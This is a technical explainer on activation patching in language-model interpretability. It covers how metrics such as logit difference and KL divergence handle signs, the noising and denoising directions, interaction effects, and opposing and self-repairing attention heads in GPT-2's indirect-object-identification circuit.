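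Normalising a score can also reverse its sign. Zhang and Nanda divide the change in logit difference by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery. The division preserves signs when the gap is positive, but if the changed word shifts the model in the wrong direction, the gap is negative and every sign reverses. For example, an effect of +0.4 divided by a gap of −0.5 becomes −0.8. The largest ALBERT model fails the weak test on 18.5% of the Winograd pairs, so the gap isn't positive for those pairs. Yamakoshi and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't divide by the gap.

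### Why KL divergence has no side

In noising, the usual KL score compares the clean output with the patched output:

KL = Σ P(word, clean) × log [ P(word, clean) / P(word, patched) ]

The sum runs over the vocabulary and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the earlier example, patching head A changes the probabilities of Paul and George from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4 each, which gives a KL score of 0.105. Patching head B changes them to 0.7 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.046. Both scores are positive, although A supports the answer Paul and B opposes it. Heimersheim and Nanda write that KL penalises any deviation, whether positive or negative. The score also includes changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task.

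For denoising, Zhang and Nanda subtract the patched run's KL divergence from the corrupted run's, both measured against the clean run. A negative score means only that the patch moved the output further from the clean one. Suppose the correct answer is Paul, and the changed word raises Paul's probability from 0.6 in the clean run to 0.7 in the corrupted run, while lowering George's from 0.2 to 0.1. A patch that reproduces the clean output then gets a positive score of 0.046, although it lowers the odds of Paul over George from 7 to 3.

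KL detects opposing heads in some experiments but not others. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", both opposing heads had clearly negative KL scores. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, KL detected neither head, whether they used name swaps or noise. Logit difference detected both heads in all of these experiments.

A negative score in the noising version should be impossible, and *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces such scores to rounding error. When two distributions are nearly identical, the positive and negative terms in the formula almost cancel, and the rounding error can exceed the true result. At the default 32-bit precision, 1,449 of the 32,477 connections scored between components of GPT-2 small on IOI came out negative, as did 4,401 of 29,999 in GPT-2 medium. A researcher could mistake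 these rounding errors for opposing connections.

At that precision, the errors affect scores below about 10⁻⁶ and leave the 1,000 highest-scoring connections unchanged. At 16-bit precision, only 38% of the top 1,000 in GPT-2 medium were correct. Yang and colleagues removed nearly all of the errors by calculating KL directly from the logits. The usual advice is to set negative values to zero, but this hides evidence of the errors and leaves the inaccurate positive scores in place.

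It is possible to give KL a direction. *What Drives Representation Steering* (2026), which studies vectors added to a model's activations to change whether it refuses requests, notes that plain KL can give a high score to a connection that moves the output away from both the clean and the corrupted distributions. It therefore also uses

directional KL = KL(corrupted ‖ patched) − KL(clean ‖ patched)

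which increases as the output moves away from the corrupted distribution and towards the clean one. Expanding the logarithms shows how a patch changes this score:

change = Σ [ P(word, clean) − P(word, corrupted) ] × change in logit(word)

If the clean run gives Paul a probability of 0.6 and George 0.2, the corrupted run gives them 0.1 and 0.7, and all other words keep the same probabilities, the sum is exactly half the change in the logit difference. The two metrics must therefore agree on every sign. They can differ when the prompts also change the probabilities of other words. In the refusal study, the two metrics performed similarly, and the researchers kept logit difference as their main metric.

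### Tests on newer models

Most of the scores above come from GPT-2, which is seven years old, so they are weak evidence of which components matter in a current model. The floor and the ceiling are properties of probability, so they apply to a model of any size. The ceiling may be a bigger problem in a more capable model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.999, removing an opposing component can raise that probability by at most 0.001.

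Recent comparisons have found less disagreement between metrics. *Weight Patching* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with KL divergence and with a measure of how closely an internal vector matches a reference vector. The two metrics gave nearly identical maps of important attention heads and MLP neurons. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), which covers GPT-2 and the Pythia models, reached qualitatively the same conclusions with KL as with its main metrics. For Pythia-160M, however, KL was sometimes infinite because very small probabilities rounded to zero.

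Its main metrics were logit difference for tasks with single-token answers and probability difference for the rest. An opposing component can lower the probability difference, P(correct) − P(wrong), by more than it can lower P(correct) alone. If the corrupted run gives the correct answer, Paul, a probability of 0.1 and George 0.7, the component can lower P(correct) by at most 0.1, but it can lower the difference by 0.4, from −0.6 to −1.

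Agreement between metrics about which components matter is weaker evidence than agreement about their signs. In the IOI experiment with the name swap, probability and logit difference detected the same five supporting heads and disagreed only about head 11.10, so maps of all 144 heads under the two metrics could look almost the same. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics for every patch, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting logit difference most where the metrics disagree.

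## Averaging the two directions of a swap

Each model component has two scores for a Winograd pair, one from patching its activation in the "available" sentence into the "successful" sentence and one from the opposite patch. Yamakoshi and colleagues report the average of the two. The closer the two scores are, the better the average describes the component, but in some simple arrangements they don't agree at all.

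### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the disagreement with a hypothetical circuit in which two heads feed a third component, and only the third component affects the output. In an AND gate, the third component becomes active only if both heads have their clean activations. In an OR gate, one clean head is enough. With a metric of 1 when the third component is active and 0 when it isn't, the four possible states are:

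| Head 1 | Head 2 | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 1 | 1 |
| corrupted | clean | 0 | 1 |
| clean | corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Noising head 1 moves from the top row to the second. The metric falls by 1 in the AND gate but stays the same in the OR gate because head 2 is still clean. Denoising head 1 moves from the bottom row to the third. The metric rises by 1 in the OR gate but stays the same in the AND gate because head 2 is still corrupted. The same holds for head 2, so noising detects both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate, while denoising does the reverse.

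Heimersheim and Nanda describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. In another of their invented examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising shows that the vectors of both words, the head and the neuron all matter, while denoising picks out only the neuron. Restoring the head brings back "Nobel" but not "Peace", whereas the neuron's clean activation already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising can therefore favour components near the end of a chain.

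Real models have both arrangements. A head that relies on the output of an earlier head behaves like part of an AND gate. Backup heads, which take over when another head fails, behave like part of an OR gate, though they usually replace only part of the lost contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of it, so noising would still show about 30% of the original head's effect.

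Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute independently. They prove that noising recovers all inputs of AND and ADDER gates and that denoising recovers all inputs of OR and ADDER gates. They use this result to classify the connections between components in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, searching for the circuit once in each direction. Connections found only by noising count as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

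To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured the damage with KL divergence. At AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. At OR gates, removing one did very little damage. At ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The AND gates typically joined heads with different functions, while the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

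If the noising search returns many more connections than the denoising search, the classification will mislabel some ADDER connections as AND because they appear only in the larger set. Chen and colleagues deal with this by giving both circuits the same number of connections. Because they use KL divergence, the labels also don't distinguish support from opposition.

### What the average measures

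We can derive what the two-direction average means from the published definitions in four steps. As before, a is the "successful" sentence, a′ is the "available" sentence, and M is the component. Y is the log odds of Paul over George in both sentences, regardless of which man is the correct referent.

1. In the "successful" sentence, Paul is correct. The signed effect of the swap is the log odds of Paul over George before the patch minus the log odds after it:

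   Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) = noising effect

2. In the "available" sentence, George is correct. The log odds of George over Paul are −Y, so the signed effect of the swap is

   −Y(a′) − [−Y(a′, M(a))] = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) = denoising effect

3. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect:

   interaction = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

4. The average is therefore

   ½ (noising effect + denoising effect) = denoising effect + ½ interaction

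The second step depends on the metric. Exchanging the correct and wrong referents reverses only the sign of the log odds. If the metric were the probability of the correct referent, one swap would give a change in P(Paul) and the other a change in P(George), so their average would combine two different quantities.

In the invented example from the first section, noising one head lowered the log odds from 2.0 to 0.5, an effect of 1.5. If denoising the head raises them from −1.0 to −0.3, an effect of 0.7, the interaction is 0.8 and the average effect is 1.1.

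Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the interaction to split both the noising effect and the total effect:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

total effect = denoising effect + pure direct effect + interaction

The pure direct effect, which bypasses the component, is 1.5 in the example, so the total effect is 0.7 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.0. The 0.8 appears only when both the component and the rest of the model switch. The component's measured effect includes all of this 0.8 under noising, none of it under denoising, and half of it in the average.

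The Shapley value prescribes an even split of this kind. In game theory, it divides a joint payoff by giving each player the average of what they add across all the orders in which the players could join. Here the two players are the component and the rest of the model, and the payoff is the rise in Y as they switch from "available" to "successful". The component adds 0.7 if it switches first and 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 if it switches second. Its Shapley value is the mean, 1.1, and the rest of the model gets the remaining 1.9. Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't mention the Shapley value, but the result follows from their definitions.

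This division is between one component and everything else, so the averages of different components need not add up to the total effect. In an AND gate with three inputs, each input has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0. The three averages of 0.5 sum to 1.5, but the total effect is 1. A Shapley value with all three inputs as separate players would give each input a third, but computing it requires patching many combinations of components.

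The interaction can make up the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins work without the other, so the direct effect and Pearl's indirect effect are both zero, even though the treatment works. Averaging the two directions would attribute half of the benefit to the proteins.

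"Natural indirect effect" means the denoising effect for Pearl and the noising effect for Vaidvanathan and colleagues, who follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. In Pearl's terms, the noising effect is the indirect effect of the reverse change, from clean to corrupted, with its sign flipped. Pearl shows that in a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the indirect effect, so the two definitions agree. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling the denoising effect the "pure natural indirect effect" and the noising effect the "total natural indirect effect".

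### When the two directions agree

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that reaches the same point of the residual stream by another route. Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream at that point into the metric. Then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖

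∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, which measures how sharply Ψ curves. H̄ is the average of that matrix over the parallelogram whose corners are the states of the stream in the four runs, and the maximum is over the same parallelogram. The interaction can be large only if the changed word moves both the component and the rest of the stream a long way, and the later layers' response to these two movements is strongly curved.

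In a simplified example, the component produces a number m, the rest of the model produces a number r, and a later layer multiplies them, much as attention multiplies queries by keys. The table gives the effects for three sizes of change.

| Change in m | Change in r | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
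| 1 to 1.1 | 1 to 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Halving both changes halves the denoising effect but cuts the interaction to a quarter. So as two prompts become more alike, the interaction shrinks faster than the effects, and the two directions give increasingly similar results.

The interaction is zero if the component doesn't change between the prompts, if nothing else changes, or if the later layers simply add the two contributions. Transformers contain operations that don't simply add, including the softmax in attention and the normalisation of the residual stream. A nonlinear metric can also create an interaction. Suppose Paul and George are the only possible answers and swapping a head's output changes the log odds of Paul by 1.0 in either sentence. Noising lowers the log odds from 2.0 to 1.0, and denoising raises them from −1.0 to 0, so the interaction is zero. Measured by the probability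 of Paul, the same two patches have effects of 0.15 and 0.23, a difference that comes entirely from converting log odds into probabilities.

To see how often the directions disagree, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by mean noising effect and again by mean denoising effect. They compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

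| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | one gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of the year become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
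| IOI | unrelated names replace all the names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | the last two digits of the year become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Both results are for GPT-2 small on the IOI task, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 is due to the choice of corrupted prompt. Vaidvanathan and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on how similar the two prompts are in meaning. This would also explain why Vig and colleagues found roughly equal effects in the two directions when they changed a single pronoun in sentences from WinoBias, a dataset for studying gender bias in pronoun resolution. They then assumed there was no interaction.

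But a small difference in the text doesn't guarantee that the two directions agree. The Greater-Than prompts differ only in two digits, yet the correlation between the two directions is about 0.5 in the smallest model and 0.10 in the largest GPT-2. The bound depends on how far the activations move and how the later layers respond. A researcher therefore has to measure both directions even for a Winograd pair, whose sentences differ by one word.

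A high correlation also doesn't show that the interactions are small. If every head's noising effect were exactly twice its denoising effect, the rankings would be identical and the correlation would be 1, but each interaction would be as large as the head's denoising effect.

An interpretability method's good results on artificial test models can be misleading, because those models may have few of the interactions found in trained ones. Tracr, for example, compiles human-written programs into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know in advance what each part does. Vaidvanathan and colleagues checked 129 such programs and found practically no interaction anywhere in 99 of them. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so most contributions simply add.

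### What the average gains

Neither sentence in a Winograd pair is naturally the clean one, but the choice doesn't affect the average. If a researcher relabels the "available" sentence as clean and measures the log odds of George over Paul, the old noising effect becomes the new denoising effect and vice versa. The interaction keeps its size but changes sign.

Relabelling also turns an AND gate into an OR gate. Suppose the model favours Paul only if two heads both have their "successful" activations. This is an AND gate when the "successful" sentence is the clean one. When the "available" sentence is clean, it is an OR gate, because a single head with its "available" activation is enough to stop the model from favouring Paul. Since the choice of clean sentence is arbitrary, neither name describes the mechanism by itself.

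Averaging also removes artefacts that shift the log odds toward the same name in both sentences. Suppose any patch to a certain head adds 0.3 to the log odds for Paul in either sentence, just by disturbing the model. In the running example, the noising effect falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the denoising effect rises from 0.7 to 1.0, so the average is still 1.1. Averaging doesn't cancel general damage. In the earlier example of a patch that reduced both names to a probability of 0.05, the apparent effects of +1.10 and +1.95 average about +1.5.

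Some studies combine the two directions of a swap without measuring both for each pair. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) is a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks built from pairs such as "The author near the senators" (is) and "The authors near the senators" (are). It patches along one direction of the activation space rather than replacing the whole vector, but it uses the same score, the log odds before the patch minus the log odds after it. For each test item, a random draw decides which kind of sentence receives the patch, and the benchmark then averages over items.

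If each kind is equally likely to receive the patch, this procedure estimates the same average as patching every pair both ways. But it gives only one score per pair, so we can't calculate the interaction for an individual pair. Arora and colleagues interpret a log odds ratio of zero as no causal effect. That is reasonable for one swap, at least for effects this metric measures, but large effects that cancel can also average to zero.

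### What the average loses

The next table shows how different components can have the same average. The gates' numbers come from the example above, with each ADDER input contributing 0.5. The last two rows are invented.

| Component | Noising effect | Denoising effect | Interaction | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input of an AND gate | 1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| Input of an OR gate | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |
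| Input of an ADDER gate | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Component whose sign changes | +1.2 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Weak component | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |

The inputs of all three gates have an average effect of 0.5, but corrupting one input breaks the behaviour in the AND gate, does nothing in the OR gate, and halves the output in the ADDER gate. Someone who wanted to disable the behaviour would need to know which of these applies, and they can't tell this from the average.

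The component with effects of +1.2 and −1.0 is a worse case. Its original activation strongly supports the correct referent in one sentence and strongly opposes it in the other. The average makes it appear to slightly support the correct referent in both, and a threshold on the average would probably discard it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured opposite signs in the two directions for several heads in GPT-2 small. They compare such reversals to a study of stomach infections in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, so an average over all ages would have concealed both results.

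The +0.1 is the correct mean of the two effects and the correct Shapley value. It measures how much the component contributes on balance, but a researcher who wants to know what the component does in a particular sentence needs the separate effects.

### Averaging logarithms, not odds ratios

The results above hold only if the researcher takes logarithms before averaging. Suppose the odds ratio (odds before the patch divided by odds after it) is 4 for one swap and 1/4 for the other. The component then raises the odds of the correct referent in one sentence by the same factor as it lowers them in the other.

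| Score | One swap | Other swap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds before / odds after | 4 | 1/4 | 2.125 |
| Odds after / odds before | 1/4 | 4 | 2.125 |
| Log odds before − log odds after | +1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |

The average ratio is 2.125 in both rows, but a ratio above 1 means support in the first row and opposition in the second. The same data therefore suggest a supporting component or an opposing one, depending on which number the researcher chose as the numerator. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios gives zero in both rows.

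Averaging raw ratios with "before" on top overstates support whenever the two ratios differ, and it can turn a negative sign positive. This happens because the ordinary mean of two different positive numbers is always larger than their geometric mean, which is what one gets by averaging the logarithms and converting back. For example, ratios of 3 and 0.2 average 1.6, which looks like support, but the mean of their logarithms is −0.26. An average of raw ratios below 1 is safe evidence of opposition on balance, but an average above 1 could mean either support or opposition.

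Yamakoshi and colleagues describe their effects as positive or negative, which makes sense only if the effects are logarithms. Arora and colleagues explicitly take the logarithm before averaging in their formula.

### What to report beside the average

The most useful addition to the average is the two separate effects, which the researcher has already computed, each with a confidence interval. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026) does this in a study of language models that use external tools. It patches activations between adversarial and benign versions of 50 cases in which an attacker has tampered with a tool. At layers 48 and 64, both directions give a shift of about +0.09. Layer 32 has no detectable effect in either direction, and layer 16 has a negative effect in both. An average of +0.09 alone would not have ruled out a shift of +0.18 in one direction and none in the other.

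The interaction is worth reporting for its own sake. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that it can carry important clinical information, though statisticians often treat it as a nuisance. Vaidvanathan and colleagues take the same view of language models, where a positive interaction means that the switch in the rest of the model makes the component's effect more positive. They recommend treating the interaction as a warning that a conclusion may depend on the prompts.

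With Winograd pairs, the sign of the interaction depends on which sentence is labelled clean. If the labels are arbitrary, positive and negative interactions will tend to cancel over many pairs, even if each one is large. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the mean absolute difference between the two effects, or the share of pairs in which the effects differ in sign. To keep the sign, they can assign the labels by a rule, such as always treating the sentence in which the pronoun refers to the first-named person as clean.

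## Components that oppose the correct answer, and when their sign changes

The best-studied opposing components are two attention heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10. Wang and colleagues found them while studying how the model completes indirect object identification (IOI) prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the answer is "Mary". Both heads lower the logit of "Mary". A later study found that the same behaviour helps the model on ordinary text. Head 10.7 can also support the correct name when certain other heads are removed.

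### The circuit around the two heads

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect which name occurs twice, others steer attention away from that name, and the last ones copy the remaining name to the output.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
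| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position |
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | use that copy to detect the repetition |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | bring this information to the end of the prompt and steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
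| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | contribute more to the answer when the Name Movers are missing |

The S-Inhibition heads send the Name Movers one signal about which name to avoid and another about which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the signals by patching in activations from sentences in which one or both pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference fell from 3.55 in the unpatched model to 1.77 with the name signal reversed, to −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and to −3.16 with both reversed. The model therefore relies more on where the repeated name appears than on which name it is.

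### What the Negative Name Movers write

Wang and colleagues found both the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers by patching each head's direct contribution to the logits. To see what a head would write if it attended to one name alone, they took the model's vector for that name after the first MLP, passed it through the weights that produce the head's output, and converted the result into logits.

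For the Name Movers, the name was among the five highest tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name was among the top five 98% of the time after the researchers reversed the sign of the output, compared with 12% for an average head. The two heads therefore suppress whatever name they attend to, and on this task they attend mostly to the correct name.

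The two heads also partly cover for each other. Wang and colleagues measured the logit difference in the isolated circuit, with averages in place of all other heads, and then removed the Negative Name Movers:

| Heads removed from the circuit | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| none | 2.62 |
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| 10.7 and 11.10 | 4.07 |

Removing head 10.7 raises the difference by 0.65 if head 11.10 is present and by 0.94 if it isn't. So measuring the effect of a single opposing head can underestimate how strongly the pair opposes the answer.

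Wang and colleagues guessed that the Negative Name Movers hedge against confident mistakes. They also found a hint that this behaviour wasn't specific to names. They gave the model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, so that the second half could be predicted from the first. Most of the Name Movers and Backup Name Movers favoured the correct next token, and the Negative Name Movers opposed it.

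### Copy suppression

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that the head mainly stops the model from repeating words too readily. In their example, the model should continue "All's fair in love and" with "war", not repeat "love".

1. Earlier components predict that a word from the context will come next, in this case "love".
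2. Head 10.7 matches this prediction against the context and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

In the IOI sentence, the Name Movers in layer 9 predict "Mary". Because "Mary" occurs in the context, head 10.7 attends to it and lowers its logit. This mechanism also explains why 10.7 and 11.10 compensate for each other. Head 10.7 normally weakens the prediction of "Mary" before it reaches 11.10 in the next layer, so if 10.7 is missing, 11.10 receives a stronger prediction and suppresses it more.

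The head's weights fit this account. McDougall and colleagues calculated which token head 10.7 would attend to most if the model were predicting a given token, and for 95.72% of the vocabulary it was the predicted token itself. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to a token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowers most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

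To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, they reduced the head to this mechanism. The reduced head could read only from the 5% of context tokens that the model most strongly predicted at that point, and could only lower the logits of the tokens it attended to. The comparison was a head whose direct contribution they had replaced with its average:

share explained = 1 − (KL divergence with the reduced head / KL divergence with the averaged head)

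Both divergences are measured from the full model's output and averaged over OpenWebText. The share is 76.9%, and it rises to 88.1% for the 1% of predictions where the head matters most.

The 76.9% figure depends on the metric. The share is 82% when measured by the net change in loss, the penalty that training minimises, but 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss. Many other late heads also keep more than 50% of their effect under the kinds of reduction this test uses, so 76.9% is less than 76.9 points above what an unrelated head would score. Copy suppression is still probably the main thing head 10.7 does.

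### Why the same head helps on ordinary text

A word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again, so copying from the context is a reasonable strategy, but it also produces many errors. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", a model that copies too readily predicts "Adobe" again, while the text continues with "passwords". Lowering the probability of "Adobe" makes the correct word more likely. In IOI, the word that the Name Movers copy is almost always correct, so suppressing it almost always makes the correct answer less likely.

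Even on ordinary text, head 10.7 harms nearly as many predictions as it helps. It still lowers the loss on average, so its helpful effects must be larger than its harmful ones. Most heads in the last three layers also make the prediction worse on more than a quarter of tokens.

McDougall and colleagues also found support for the guess that these heads limit the model's confidence. Most heads make the output distribution more concentrated, but head 10.7 spreads it out. Removing its direct contribution turns GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. They don't conclude that this is why the head developed, because better calibration could be a by-product of correcting indiscriminate copying. The head might also compensate for GPT-2's use of the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. That can't be the full explanation, since they also found copy suppression,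 though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

A much simpler model provides some evidence for calibration. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy suppression in small transformers that learn to sort lists. The suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head and doesn't receive its output, so it can't be responding to a particular mistake. Instead, it slightly adjusts the copying head's contribution. How far this carries over to language is unclear.

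A head can also support the correct answer by suppressing the other name. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looks for the most helpful head of this kind in models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, the selected head attends from the end of the prompt to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average weights of 0.934, 0.336 and 0.527 respectively. Removing the head weakens the model's preference for the correct name. If the correct name is "Mary", a head that suppresses "John" is a supporting component, but a head that performs the same operation on "Mary" is an opposing one.

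### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads made up for the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. Wang and colleagues classified eight of these heads as Backup Name Movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Before the removal, four of the eight resemble weak Name Movers. Of the other four, heads 10.2 and 11.9 copy both names, 11.2 mostly copies "John", and 9.7 attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit.

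The Negative Name Movers changed too. Both opposed "Mary" less after the removal, and the direct contribution of 10.7 became positive. McDougall and colleagues explain how two kinds of heads with opposite effects can both contribute to the repair:

| Head | When the Name Movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the Name Movers are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | attends to "Mary" more | lowers its logit | suppresses "Mary" less |
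| Backup | attends to "Mary" less | raises its logit | copies "Mary" more |

McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair by dividing the change in its direct contribution by the total change across all later components. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39%. Copy suppression alone would make a head's opposition fade towards zero, so it doesn't obviously explain why head 10.7 goes past zero and starts to help. But they did find that the negative heads respond to more of the Name Movers' output than the part that predicts "Mary".

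A change in a head's contribution doesn't by itself show that the head compensates for the removal of other heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether backup heads compensate for the loss of the Name Movers. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they removed the Name Movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response makes up for part of the loss.

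Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found self-repair in language models trained without dropout, where other attention layers compensated when one was removed. It also found that late MLP layers lower the probability of the model's top prediction, so opposition isn't confined to a few attention heads.

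Self-repair also occurs outside artificial sentences. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for every head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. For many heads in the later layers, self-repair partly compensates when the head is removed. It even occurs for heads in the last layer, where no later head or MLP can compensate. Some of the repair there must come from the final normalisation, which rescales whatever remains in the residual stream.

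### Signs that change when other heads are missing

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how the IOI heads depend on one another, using 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names. To remove a head or a group of heads, they patched in its activations from the corrupted prompt. They then measured the noising effects of the remaining components again:

| Component | Effect in the intact model | What they removed | Effect after the removal |
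|---|---|---|---|
| Head 11.2 | −0.36 | the three Name Movers | +0.24 |
| Head 10.7 | −1.25 | the three Name Movers | +0.27 |
| Head 10.7 | −1.25 | S-Inhibition head 8.6 | −0.62 |
| Head 11.10 | −0.83 | S-Inhibition head 8.6 | −0.41 |
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | +1.44 | the 26 heads of the circuit | −1.08 |

Head 11.2 is listed as a backup, but it opposes the correct name in the intact model and supports it only when the Name Movers are missing. Its effect also changes the most of the eight backups. The changes in their separate effects add up to about 1.06, and 11.2 accounts for more than half of that.

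The results for head 8.6 fit copy suppression. Without this head, the Name Movers should be worse at excluding "John" and should predict "Mary" less strongly, so the Negative Name Movers would have less to suppress.

The last row concerns heads that Wang and colleagues left out of the circuit. Together, these heads help the model when the circuit works but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed. As a result, removing all 144 heads lowers the logit difference by 3.68, while removing only the circuit lowers it by 4.75. This held for 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't be responsible.

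A component's effect can also have different signs under noising and denoising. Name Mover 9.6 has a denoising effect of +1.085 and a noising effect of −0.473. Replacing it in the intact model improves the logit difference, although its direct contribution clearly favours "Mary". An ordinary patch also changes the outputs of later heads, and that change seems to outweigh the loss of 9.6. A similar case appears in the circuit knockouts by Wang and colleagues, where removing 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 were already gone raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

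### Reversals without a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent backup components were already working against the main component, rather than staying idle until it failed. On their account, removing the main component merely ends this opposition. They tested the idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a task of judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect of changing a statement from true to false.

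Instead of simply removing these main neurons, they varied the strength of their signal, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = 0 they don't distinguish true from false, and at λ = −1 they have the values from the opposite statement. At each strength, the researchers measured the signed effect of individual components further along in the model. They found that it roughly follows a straight line:

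signed effect = s + gλ

Here s is the component's effect when the main neurons carry no signal, and g measures how strongly the component responds to that signal. If g is negative, the component works against the main neurons. The following values are invented:

| Component | s | g | Normal (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
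| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 |

Component A switches from opposing the correct answer to supporting it at λ = 0.6, although the component itself does not change at that point. Component B looks irrelevant in the normal model because its two contributions cancel. Removing the signal makes it look like a backup component that has just become active.

Of the 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions aren't representative, because the researchers chose components whose weights visibly promote or suppress words related to truth. Lines with these slopes predicted later measurements at intermediate strengths, with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In Qwen2.5-7B, one neuron went from −5.7 to +8.7 as the researchers weakened and then reversed the main signal.

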